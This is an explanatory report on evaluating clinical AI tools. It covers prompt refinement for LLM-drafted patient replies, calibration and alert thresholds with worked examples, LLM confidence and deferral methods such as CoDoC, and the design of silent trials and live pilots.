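At UW Health, Afshar and colleagues started with a prompt written by clinical informaticians, generated 20 paraphrases, and chose among them partly by how closely the resulting drafts resembled experts' sample answers. After the prompt changed, thumbs-down ratings among 27 physicians fell from 12.0% to 8.2% of drafts, but use also fell, from 20% to 15%. Use rose to 36% after 17 nurses joined and staff received more training, although the researchers report no further change to the prompt. Use therefore depends heavily on who receives the drafts. Similarity to a sample answer is also a weak test of safety, because a draft can match most of the wording and still omit the one urgent question.

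*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City and found that use of the AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% with prompt refinements. However, the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

At UCHealth, English and colleagues revised the prompt in response to comments from staff in nine clinics. They added the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note and emphasized brevity more. Some drafts became more useful, such as one that repeated a diet the doctor had already recommended for menopause symptoms. But staff used only 12% of 21,323 drafts, and 5 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed that significant edits were rarely needed.

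The Ohio State pilot shows most clearly which errors remain after refinement. Six primary care clinicians worked with analysts through five rounds of changes for general messages and four for clerical ones, reviewing 30 to 200 drafts per round. Two dropped out, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. Lee and colleagues then found at least one communication fault in 73% of 201 drafts from the last rounds. Some of the patient messages had appeared in earlier rounds, so the fault rate might have been higher on new ones. The reviewers also saw no charts, so they could not have caught a draft that relied on an outdated medication list.

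The Ohio State pilot used GPT-3.5, and UW Health and UCHealth used GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these error rates are a poor guide to current tools.

### The Dartmouth analysis

For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected about 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians. They set aside 144,000 for training models and tested drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

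No clinician edited the drafts. The researchers compared each one with a clinician's own reply to the same message, and an LLM judged which sentences matched. Suppose the clinician's reply has 6 sentences, the draft has 10, and 3 match. Recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, is 3 of 6, or 50%. Precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, is 3 of 10, or 30%. The edit-F1 score combines the two:

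edit-F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.30 ÷ (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.375

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as the expected reduction in editing, so they describe their best models' scores of 0.25 to 0.26 as a 25% to 26% reduction. But that reduction is relative to a draft with nothing worth keeping. In the example, the clinician deletes 7 sentences and adds 3, which makes 10 changes. With a useless draft of the same length, she would delete 10 and add 6, which makes 16 changes, so the example draft reduces editing by 37.5%. With no draft, she would only have to write 6 sentences.

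Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing may take longer than writing. The scores are consistent with that, but the researchers did not measure time. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, and the score does not include the time spent reading and checking a draft.

Clinicians also write different replies from one another. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 0.24. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean a draft is wrong, and one shared prompt is unlikely to suit everyone.

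The study also tested a prompt that drew on clinicians' advice. Thirteen primary care doctors and nurses helped identify eight types of content in good replies, and the researchers added a short description of each to a plain prompt. The table gives the share of replies with each type, averaged over three small models.

| Content | Clinicians | Plain prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
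| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% | 18% |

The revised prompt made the models ask far more questions, but not necessarily the right ones. For messages that nurses answered without a time limit, the drafts covered only about 7% of the nurses' symptom questions under either prompt. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who reported persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

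The revised prompt did not reduce editing for the small models either. Among the larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the partly synthetic messages rose from 0.23 to 0.26, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 0.25 to 0.22. A hospital that changes models therefore needs to test its prompt again.

### When to change something else

Lee and colleagues think that giving the model access to notes, earlier messages and local clinic policies could prevent some of the faults they found, such as wrong assumptions about how the clinic works. They expect it to be harder to correct faults that occur when the model misunderstands the patient's question.

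Sometimes drafting a reply is the wrong task for the tool. The woman with the swollen calf may need a phone call, because even a well-worded question could sit unread in her inbox overnight. The tool should send her message straight to a nurse. The New York hospital could have avoided many unnecessary drafts by predicting which messages needed a reply.

Other faults require a different model or more training. In the Dartmouth study, the revised prompt did not stop the small models from offering too many medical assessments. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, and the share of drafts with an assessment fell to 28%, close to the clinicians' 34%. Symptom questions appeared in 29% of the drafts.

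Training on clinicians' ordinary replies worked less well, and only 2% of the resulting drafts included symptom questions. Clinicians had asked such questions in 5% of the real replies in the test data, while nurses with unlimited time asked them in 23% of theirs. The models probably learned the habits of busy clinicians. Before a model is trained on past replies, clinicians need to decide whether those replies are good enough to imitate.

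### Evidence that better prompts improve safety

There is moderate evidence that clinicians can make AI-drafted replies to patients more useful, but weak evidence that their prompts make care safer. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found 35 studies of such drafts. Several studies found that drafts were better when prompts were revised repeatedly and included more context from the chart, but in live pilots staff used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent.

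None of the live projects at Sutter, UW Health, New York or UCHealth reported how many serious errors reached patients before and after a prompt change. The changes in use and ratings could also have come from growing familiarity with the tool, different messages or new staff. The Dartmouth researchers avoided that problem by running both prompts on the same messages, but they measured how closely the output resembled clinicians' replies, not harm.

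A direct test would need many drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and a new prompt halves that rate. If each prompt answers different messages, clinicians would have to review about 900 drafts per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Lee and colleagues' reviewers read 201 drafts in total.

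## Calibrating confidence and setting alert thresholds

Many tools attach a number to their output, such as a 20% risk of sepsis or 90% confidence in a diagnosis. Clinicians can compare these numbers with what happened to past patients. They also have to decide how high the risk must be before the tool sends an alert.

### Correct ranking and correct probabilities

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. AUROC measures only the ranking. In a well-calibrated model, the predicted risks match how often the event occurs; for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Halving every risk predicted by such a model would not change its AUROC, but a patient with a true risk of 40% would appear to have a risk of 20%.

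Suppose a hospital tests a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate within a day. The figures are invented.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted events | Actual events | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 30 | 24 | 4% |
| 300 | 20% | 60 | 36 | 12% |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 35 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 15% (average) | 150 | 95 | 9.5% |

The model ranks the three groups correctly, with an AUROC of 0.73, but it overstates the risk in every group. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, and the 60% group's point is the furthest away.

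Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

ECE = sum of (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |observed risk − predicted risk|

ECE = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.055

The average error of 5.5 percentage points obscures a gap of 25 points among the patients at highest risk. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) therefore adds two measures. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, here 0.25. Calibration bias is the average prediction minus the average result, here 0.15 − 0.095 = 0.055, and a positive value means the model is overconfident.

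The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted risk, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The model's Brier score is 0.0857, where lower is better. Giving every patient the ward's average risk of 9.5% would score 0.0860, so the model's probabilities are barely more accurate than using no model, even though its ranking of patients is useful. If the hospital replaced the predictions with the observed risks, the score would improve to 0.0775.

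The calibration intercept and slope describe the kind of error. Statisticians convert each risk to log odds, written logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fit this line to the outcomes by logistic regression:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too spread out. The intercept, a, should be 0, and statisticians usually estimate it with b fixed at 1. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average. In the example, the slope is 0.76 and the intercept is −0.64, so the model has both faults.

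### What recalibration does to the alerts

Suppose the tool alerts a nurse when the predicted risk is 15% or more. The hospital then recalibrates the model so that its predictions match the observed risks. The middle group's prediction drops from 20% to 12%, and those 300 patients no longer trigger an alert.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | 100 |
| Events with an alert | 71 | 35 |
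| Events without an alert | 24 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 35% |

Nurses would welcome 300 fewer alerts. But 36 patients who deteriorate, and who would previously have triggered an alert, now do not.

Whether clinicians should accept this depends on why they chose 15%. If they decided that a true risk of 15% justifies an interruption, the recalibrated alerts are the ones they wanted, and the old model was interrupting them for patients whose risk was only 12%. If they chose 15% because it caught three-quarters of cases in testing, the threshold should be adjusted to match the recalibrated scores. Recalibration has not changed how the patients rank, so a new threshold of 10% would bring back exactly the same 400 alerts.

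With 36 events among 300 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the middle group's risk is about 9% to 16%, so the true risk could be slightly above the threshold. A committee that approves a recalibration should review the threshold at the same meeting.

### Deriving the threshold

Let B be the benefit of an alert for a patient who is going to deteriorate, and H the harm of a needless alert. For a patient with risk p, an alert does more good than harm on average when:

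p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (H + B)

If clinicians think a true alert does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. A threshold of 15% means they would accept at most 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.7 needless alerts for each true one. The middle group produces 264 needless alerts and 36 true ones, or 7.3 to 1.

The team can compare the two sets of alerts by counting the true alerts in each and subtracting the needless ones, weighted by the agreed exchange rate. Statisticians call the result net benefit.

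| Alerts | One true alert justifies 5.7 needless ones | One true alert justifies 9 needless ones |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (71 true, 329 needless) | 71 − 329 ÷ 5.7 = 13 | 71 − 329 ÷ 9 = 34 |
| 100 (35 true, 65 needless) | 35 − 65 ÷ 5.7 = 24 | 35 − 65 ÷ 9 = 28 |

With the same data, 100 alerts is the better choice in one column and 400 in the other. No statistical test can show which column is right, because the exchange rate is a judgement about what matters to patients and staff. Clinicians have to make that judgement.

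Clinicians will find it easier to set a threshold if they are asked a concrete question, such as how many needless bedside checks they would accept to find one deteriorating patient an hour sooner. The benefit depends on what staff can do in that hour, and on whether a nurse would have noticed the patient anyway. The harm includes unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics, and the time the nurse takes from other patients. The harm also depends on how the EHR shows the alert, since a pop-up interrupts more than a line in a list. An intensive care doctor may favour a lower threshold than the ward nurse who has to do the checks, so both should have a say.

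The formula assumes that every needless alert does the same harm, which is doubtful on a busy ward. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that a threshold that finds more cases can still make care worse if the extra referrals exceed what specialists can handle. Staff also become less likely to accept alerts as they repeat. The four-hundredth alert may therefore do more harm than the fortieth, and a hospital may need a higher threshold than the formula gives or more staff to respond.

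### Three ways to recalibrate

Every recalibration method uses data from the hospital's past patients with known outcomes, so clinicians must first define the outcome, as they did for validation.

Platt scaling estimates both a and b in the line above, then uses the line to correct new predictions. In the example, a is −0.93 and b is 0.76, which turns predictions of 5%, 20% and 60% into 4%, 12% and 35%. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can work with fairly little data. A common rule of thumb for checking a risk model is at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, and the example falls just short with 95 events. Platt scaling does badly when the errors don't follow a smooth curve, for instance if a model is accurate at 10% and 50% but far too high at 30%.

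Isotonic regression recalibrates scores by assuming only that the true risk never falls as the score rises. If patients scored at 30% had an observed risk of 14%, and an equal number scored at 40% had an observed risk of 10%, the method would merge the groups and give both 12%. Because it assumes so little, it needs more data than less flexible methods, often a thousand patients or more, and many more if the event is rare. With too few patients, it copies chance variation into the new predictions.

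Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number, T, before converting them into probabilities. Engineers often use it for overconfident neural networks that choose between several answers. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which answer comes first. The method needs the raw scores and a set of cases with known answers, but it can work with fewer cases than the other methods because it estimates only one number. It cannot correct the ward model, whose 60% has to become 35%, because for a yes-or-no prediction it moves risks towards or away from 50% but never across it.

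With any of these methods, the team should check the result on later patients whose data it did not use for the correction. It will also have to repeat the work when patients or practice change.

### How confident is an LLM?

An LLM that comments on a treatment plan does not come with a tested risk estimate. The simplest way to gauge its confidence is to ask the model how confident it is.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. Newer models have since replaced those LLMs.

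| Model | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin but 0.141 for those about social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so chance accounts for some of the error. An underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to suggest that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong.

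An LLM builds its answer from tokens, which are small pieces of text, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, that letter's token probability can serve as a measure of confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the confidence the models stated. It tested nine models in 2024 on about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models nearly always stated high confidence, in multiples of five. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100% and was right about 60% of the time.

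The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. Token probability did better than stated confidence in every model, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC for both signals. With the best cut-off for each signal, 26% of GPT-4o's wrong answers passed the stated confidence threshold and 13% passed the token probability threshold.

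The best cut-off for GPT-4o's token probability was so close to 1 that it rounds to 100%. The signal is good for sorting answers, but clinicians shouldn't take the raw number as the chance that an answer is right. Some vendors don't release token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. In a paragraph of free text, a low probability may reflect an unusual choice of words rather than uncertainty about the medical content.

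A hospital can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a test of small models on questions about medical images, this method gave better calibration than stated confidence but took more computing. Rewording the prompt did not consistently improve calibration. Answers can agree and still be wrong, since an LLM that relies on a two-year-old kidney result may recommend the same wrong dose ten times out of ten. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured agreement on questions designed to expose rigid thinking, and even the best models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident.

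These results favour token probability and repeated sampling over stated confidence, but studies outside medicine conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which signal looks best can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. A hospital should therefore test its chosen signal on its own task. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) examines whether confidence remains reliable when clinical information is uncertain or no option is correct. For a similar test of the treatment-plan tool, the team could delete the kidney result from some records and see whether confidence falls.

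### Whether clinicians' feedback improves LLM confidence

There is little evidence that prompting improves calibration. The closest example is *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, which tested whether LLMs could locate the source of epileptic seizures from written descriptions. When the prompt included worked reasoning by an epilepsy specialist, the models' confidence rose by 21% compared with a prompt without examples. But high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer, and a rise in confidence improves calibration only if the model was underconfident before.

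Further training looks more promising. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned general-purpose models to give better confidence estimates. For token probability, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar kinds of question, and the Brier score fell from 0.31 to 0.23 on unfamiliar ones. In medicine, *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, an LLM trained to recognise when a patient's data are too limited for a firm diagnosis. Neither result shows that routine feedback from clinicians would have the same effect.

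Clinicians could still help by marking a few hundred LLM answers as right or wrong, so the hospital could apply Platt scaling to the confidence scores. A thumbs-up rating would not be enough, because in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, physicians' satisfaction with an answer had little to do with whether its citations were real.

### Withholding an answer or passing the case to a clinician

Once a tool has a usable confidence score, the hospital can set it to abstain, or give no answer, when confidence is low. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2026 benchmark that rewards this. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Under those rules, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong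 answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, that threshold would be 90%.

Abstention also withholds correct answers, as Boie and colleagues note. Based on Bentegeac and colleagues' results, GPT-4o would get about 890 of 1,000 exam questions right and 110 wrong. If it answered only when token probability was above the cut-off, it would give about 14 wrong answers, but it would also withhold about 187 right ones.

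Deferral goes further by passing the case to a clinician. This helps only if the clinician is more likely to be right on that case, so a good deferral system has to account for the accuracy of both the AI and the clinician. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022), Liu, Gallego and Barbieri trained a system to use diagnostic uncertainty in deciding which patients to defer. In detecting fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients, while an earlier method had to defer 69% to be equally accurate.

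The best-known example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow, which Google researchers and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, the earlier preprint, explain how it works with an existing AI model that the hospital cannot change:

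1. The hospital collects past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result.
2. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better. A setting controls how much weight it gives to missed disease compared with false alarms.
3. It smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases do not decide the rule.
4. For a new patient, CoDoC accepts the AI's answer if the score is in a range where the AI does better. Otherwise clinicians read the scan in the usual way, without AI.

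A hospital that has done Amoei and colleagues' paired-error audit already has most of this data. Clinicians should choose the weighting in step 2 because it is a value judgement, like setting an alert threshold.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each scan and may ask for a third opinion. With one setting, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for the radiologists alone. It produced about eight fewer false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer and required 1.4 fewer human readings per scan.

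For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI products. With the other two, no rule based on confidence scores could have significantly improved the results. Deferring cases to clinicians cannot help much if the scores don't show where the AI is weaker than they are.

A later Dutch study measured the AI's uncertainty separately, because the AI's estimate of cancer risk was not always a good guide to its reliability. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the researchers set their thresholds on half of 41,469 past mammograms and tested them on the other half. Uncertainty was low enough for the AI to read 38% of scans alone. Rates of recall for further tests (23.6 vs 23.9 per 1,000) and cancer detection (6.6 vs 6.7 per 1,000) were about the same as under double reading. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on scans with low uncertainty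 and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty measure picked out harder scans. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to need human readers.

Both studies combined AI results with readings that radiologists had already made. In live use, radiologists who receive only the uncertain scans may read them differently.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) tested a more cautious system in live screening at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every scan. The AI tagged scans it classified as clearly normal and left uncertain ones unmarked. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the system issued an alert recommending a second look.

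Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had tagged as normal. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

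The trial was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and they used it more often for scans that the AI had tagged as normal. The adjustment accounts for this, but other differences may remain. The results also cannot separate the effect of leaving uncertain scans to radiologists from that of the second-look alerts.

Some tools give a list of possible diagnoses instead of abstaining. In conformal prediction, developers use past cases to set the length of these lists so that, for example, 90% of them contain the right diagnosis. A long list means the case is uncertain. The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the past ones, and a list that contains the right diagnosis may still not be useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with the labels of several experts who had examined the same cervical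 cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### Does showing confidence help clinicians?

A confidence score should lead clinicians to follow good advice and question bad advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images, doing 100 checks without AI and 100 with it. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's advice alone, and the other half also saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty. The researchers raised the AI's error rate to 21% so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

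| Situation (AI-assisted checks per pharmacist) | No AI | Advice only | Advice and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two correct decisions out of 30 (23 compared with 25).

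Pharmacists with the uncertainty chart were slightly less accurate overall because they rejected more correctly filled bottles. In every 100 checks, they caught about one more wrong drug and rejected about two more right ones. That may be worthwhile, since a needless second check does much less harm than the wrong drug. However, 24% of the bottles in the experiment held the wrong drug, compared with about 1.5% of prescriptions in practice, so a real pharmacy would probably have many more needless rejections for each error caught.

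The evidence from diagnosis is weaker. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan asked 28 radiologists, oncologists and other breast-care professionals to judge ultrasound images with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence score. Designers hope for this caution, but it did not make participants significantly more accurate.

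The paper's abstract also states that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but the increase in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.169). The claim about overreliance rests on a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy with high confidence (p = 0.020), while an 8.7-point drop with low confidence was not significant (p = 0.675). For both p-values to be correct, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second, yet the high- and low-confidence estimates for trust are similarly precise. If someone swapped the two p-values by mistake, the accuracy estimates would also be similarly precise, and the significant drop would belong to the low-confidence images, which may have been harder.

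Clinicians can also follow bad advice even when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells after being shown the AI's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. The experts did not do the task without the score, so it may have helped a little or not at all.

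*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that accuracy in reading X-rays fell when participants saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, so the percentage may have added nothing.

In a randomised study registered at the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians assess written cases of chest pain or breathlessness with AI predictions. The researchers compare diagnostic accuracy when the predictions are shown with and without 95% confidence intervals.

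## Running a silent trial and a limited pilot

A hospital can use past patients' records to validate a model, revise its prompt and set its alert threshold, but it still has to find out whether the tool works on live data and what happens when clinicians act on its output. Hospitals usually test this in stages that expose patients to the tool gradually.

| Stage | What clinicians do | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
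|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated record | Try the tool on invented or masked patients | Confusing screens, obvious errors, missing information | Performance on live data and under time pressure |
| Silent trial | Treat patients as usual, while colleagues judge a sample of cases | Accuracy on live data, broken data feeds, number of alerts | How advice changes decisions |
| Small live pilot | Use the tool for real patients, with extra support | Delays, misunderstandings, common errors | Rare errors, effects on patients' health |
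| Wider comparison | Some work with the tool and others without it | Whether care improves | Very rare harms, later changes in performance |

Evans and colleagues note that some projects skip stages or run them in parallel. A tool that answers clinicians' questions, for example, is hard to test silently because nobody asks it anything until it is live. The hospital can run a partial silent trial by asking clinicians to write questions in advance and running them on live records.

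### Simulated records

In simulated testing, clinicians use the tool in a system that is not connected to live care. They can create dangerous situations on purpose, such as two patients with the same name or a kidney result that is two years old.

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Johns Hopkins University for testing AI that sorts patients' messages and drafts replies. It held 6,941 real messages with most identifying details masked. Five physicians, a triage nurse and a group that included patient advocates each spent 30 to 60 minutes going through it. In testing, the AI sometimes labelled a message as a relative's when the patient had written it and only mentioned a spouse. Some drafts were long and generic, and did not address the patient's concern.

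The reviewers also asked for more of each patient's history because they needed it to judge the output. The masking software had removed some drug names, which may have made the drafts worse than they would be in live use. Gleason and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they could not test whether staff would reply faster because the system was not used in live care.

### How a silent trial works

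In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patient data but the treating clinicians do not see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, specifies that the AI system must be frozen. A typical trial has five steps:

1. The team locks the model, prompt, threshold and data connections. If it has to fix a fault, it starts counting again with the new version.
2. The tool runs at the moment it would run in practice, using only what the record contains at that moment. In past records, a blood result from 9:00 may look available at 9:00 even if the laboratory did not release it until 10:00.
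3. The team stores the output where treating clinicians cannot see it. It also agrees who may break the silence if someone notices an immediate danger, such as an order for a drug to which the patient is allergic.
4. Clinicians who are not treating the patients judge a random sample of cases from the chart, without seeing the output. For an LLM that comments on treatment plans, they can list the points a good comment should make before anyone shows them the model's comment.
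5. The team compares the results with criteria it set before the trial.

The sample in step 4 has to include patients who got no alert. In the earlier sepsis example, the tool missed 10 cases among 865 patients without an alert. Clinicians who reviewed only the alerts would find none of the missed cases, and a random sample of 100 patients without alerts would contain about one. The team may need to run a computer search of all the records for likely cases, then have clinicians check those.

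Usual care can also distort the results. If a doctor treats an infection early and the patient never deteriorates, a correct warning from the silent tool may count as a false alarm.

For a ward deterioration score, the criteria might be a sensitivity of at least 70%, no more than four alerts per nurse per shift, and a score within ten minutes for 95% of patients. If clinicians choose the criteria after seeing the results, a sensitivity of 62% may seem acceptable. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke University's innovation institute works with clinicians to set targets relative to current practice before it builds a model. The institute then tests the model on data from past patients, measuring its performance, including the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to assess each one. Models that pass these tests then run silently.

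### Faults that silent trials have found

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that their model failed badly at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. Clinicians wanted a sensitivity of at least 90% because a missed blockage could do serious harm.

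| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial (523 kidney scans) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, adjusting for age and side of the body | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, also saved in the original file format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial (711 scans), retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, so it met the sensitivity target but was useless. The team first suspected a change in patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blocked right kidney. Adjusting for this made almost no difference. The main problem was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's performance.

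The retrained model also did well on new scans in the second trial, but about four in five of the scans it flagged were false alarms.

LLM tools can also do worse on live data. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches clinic notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On past notes, its F1 score for current side effects, which combines the share of real events found with the share of reported events that are real, was 0.92. During three months of silent use on 884 notes, a similar measure was 0.72. The system's severity grades matched human review in only 62% of notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in documentation and patient mix.

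Smaller drops in performance are common. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 models for laboratory tests, in which AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One possible reason is that some data in the research database were not available when the live model needed them. The researchers recommend basing the final decision to launch on silent-trial results. In *From prediction to practice*, the AUROC of a model that predicted missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 13 months. The model's most useful input was whether an appointment lacked a recorded reason, and such appointments became much rarer.

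Many published silent trials provide little evidence of clinical accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found in the same setting. No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), although an international project called CANAIRI is developing some.

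A silent trial cannot show whether a doctor would follow bad advice or ignore good advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that a silent trial cannot directly show whether the tool saves time. Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment afterwards, in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the AI. The median time per note fell from 7.1 to 4.0 minutes with the AI.

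### Designing a live pilot

In a live pilot, a small group of clinicians uses the tool for real patients. The hospital should include some sceptics, new staff and people who work nights, because enthusiasts may be more patient with the tool and better at using it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Duke's limited launch of Scout, an LLM tool that answers questions about a patient's record. Duke began with 213 people who had already worked with its innovation institute, then added specialties such as psychiatry and cardiology. Staff in those specialties could reveal problems that the first group had missed.

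Training should include examples of wrong output as well as instructions for using the screen. For its system-wide launch, Duke required clinicians to complete a course of about 11 minutes before they got access. Pilot users also need someone to call during every shift when the tool is on, and a way to do the task without it.

Watching people work can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. In a Kenyan study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), researchers shadowed clinicians and found that slow systems were delaying the AI's advice. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that redesigning the controls for starting and ending a session fixed a class of workflow problems that scoring the output with a rubric had not revealed.

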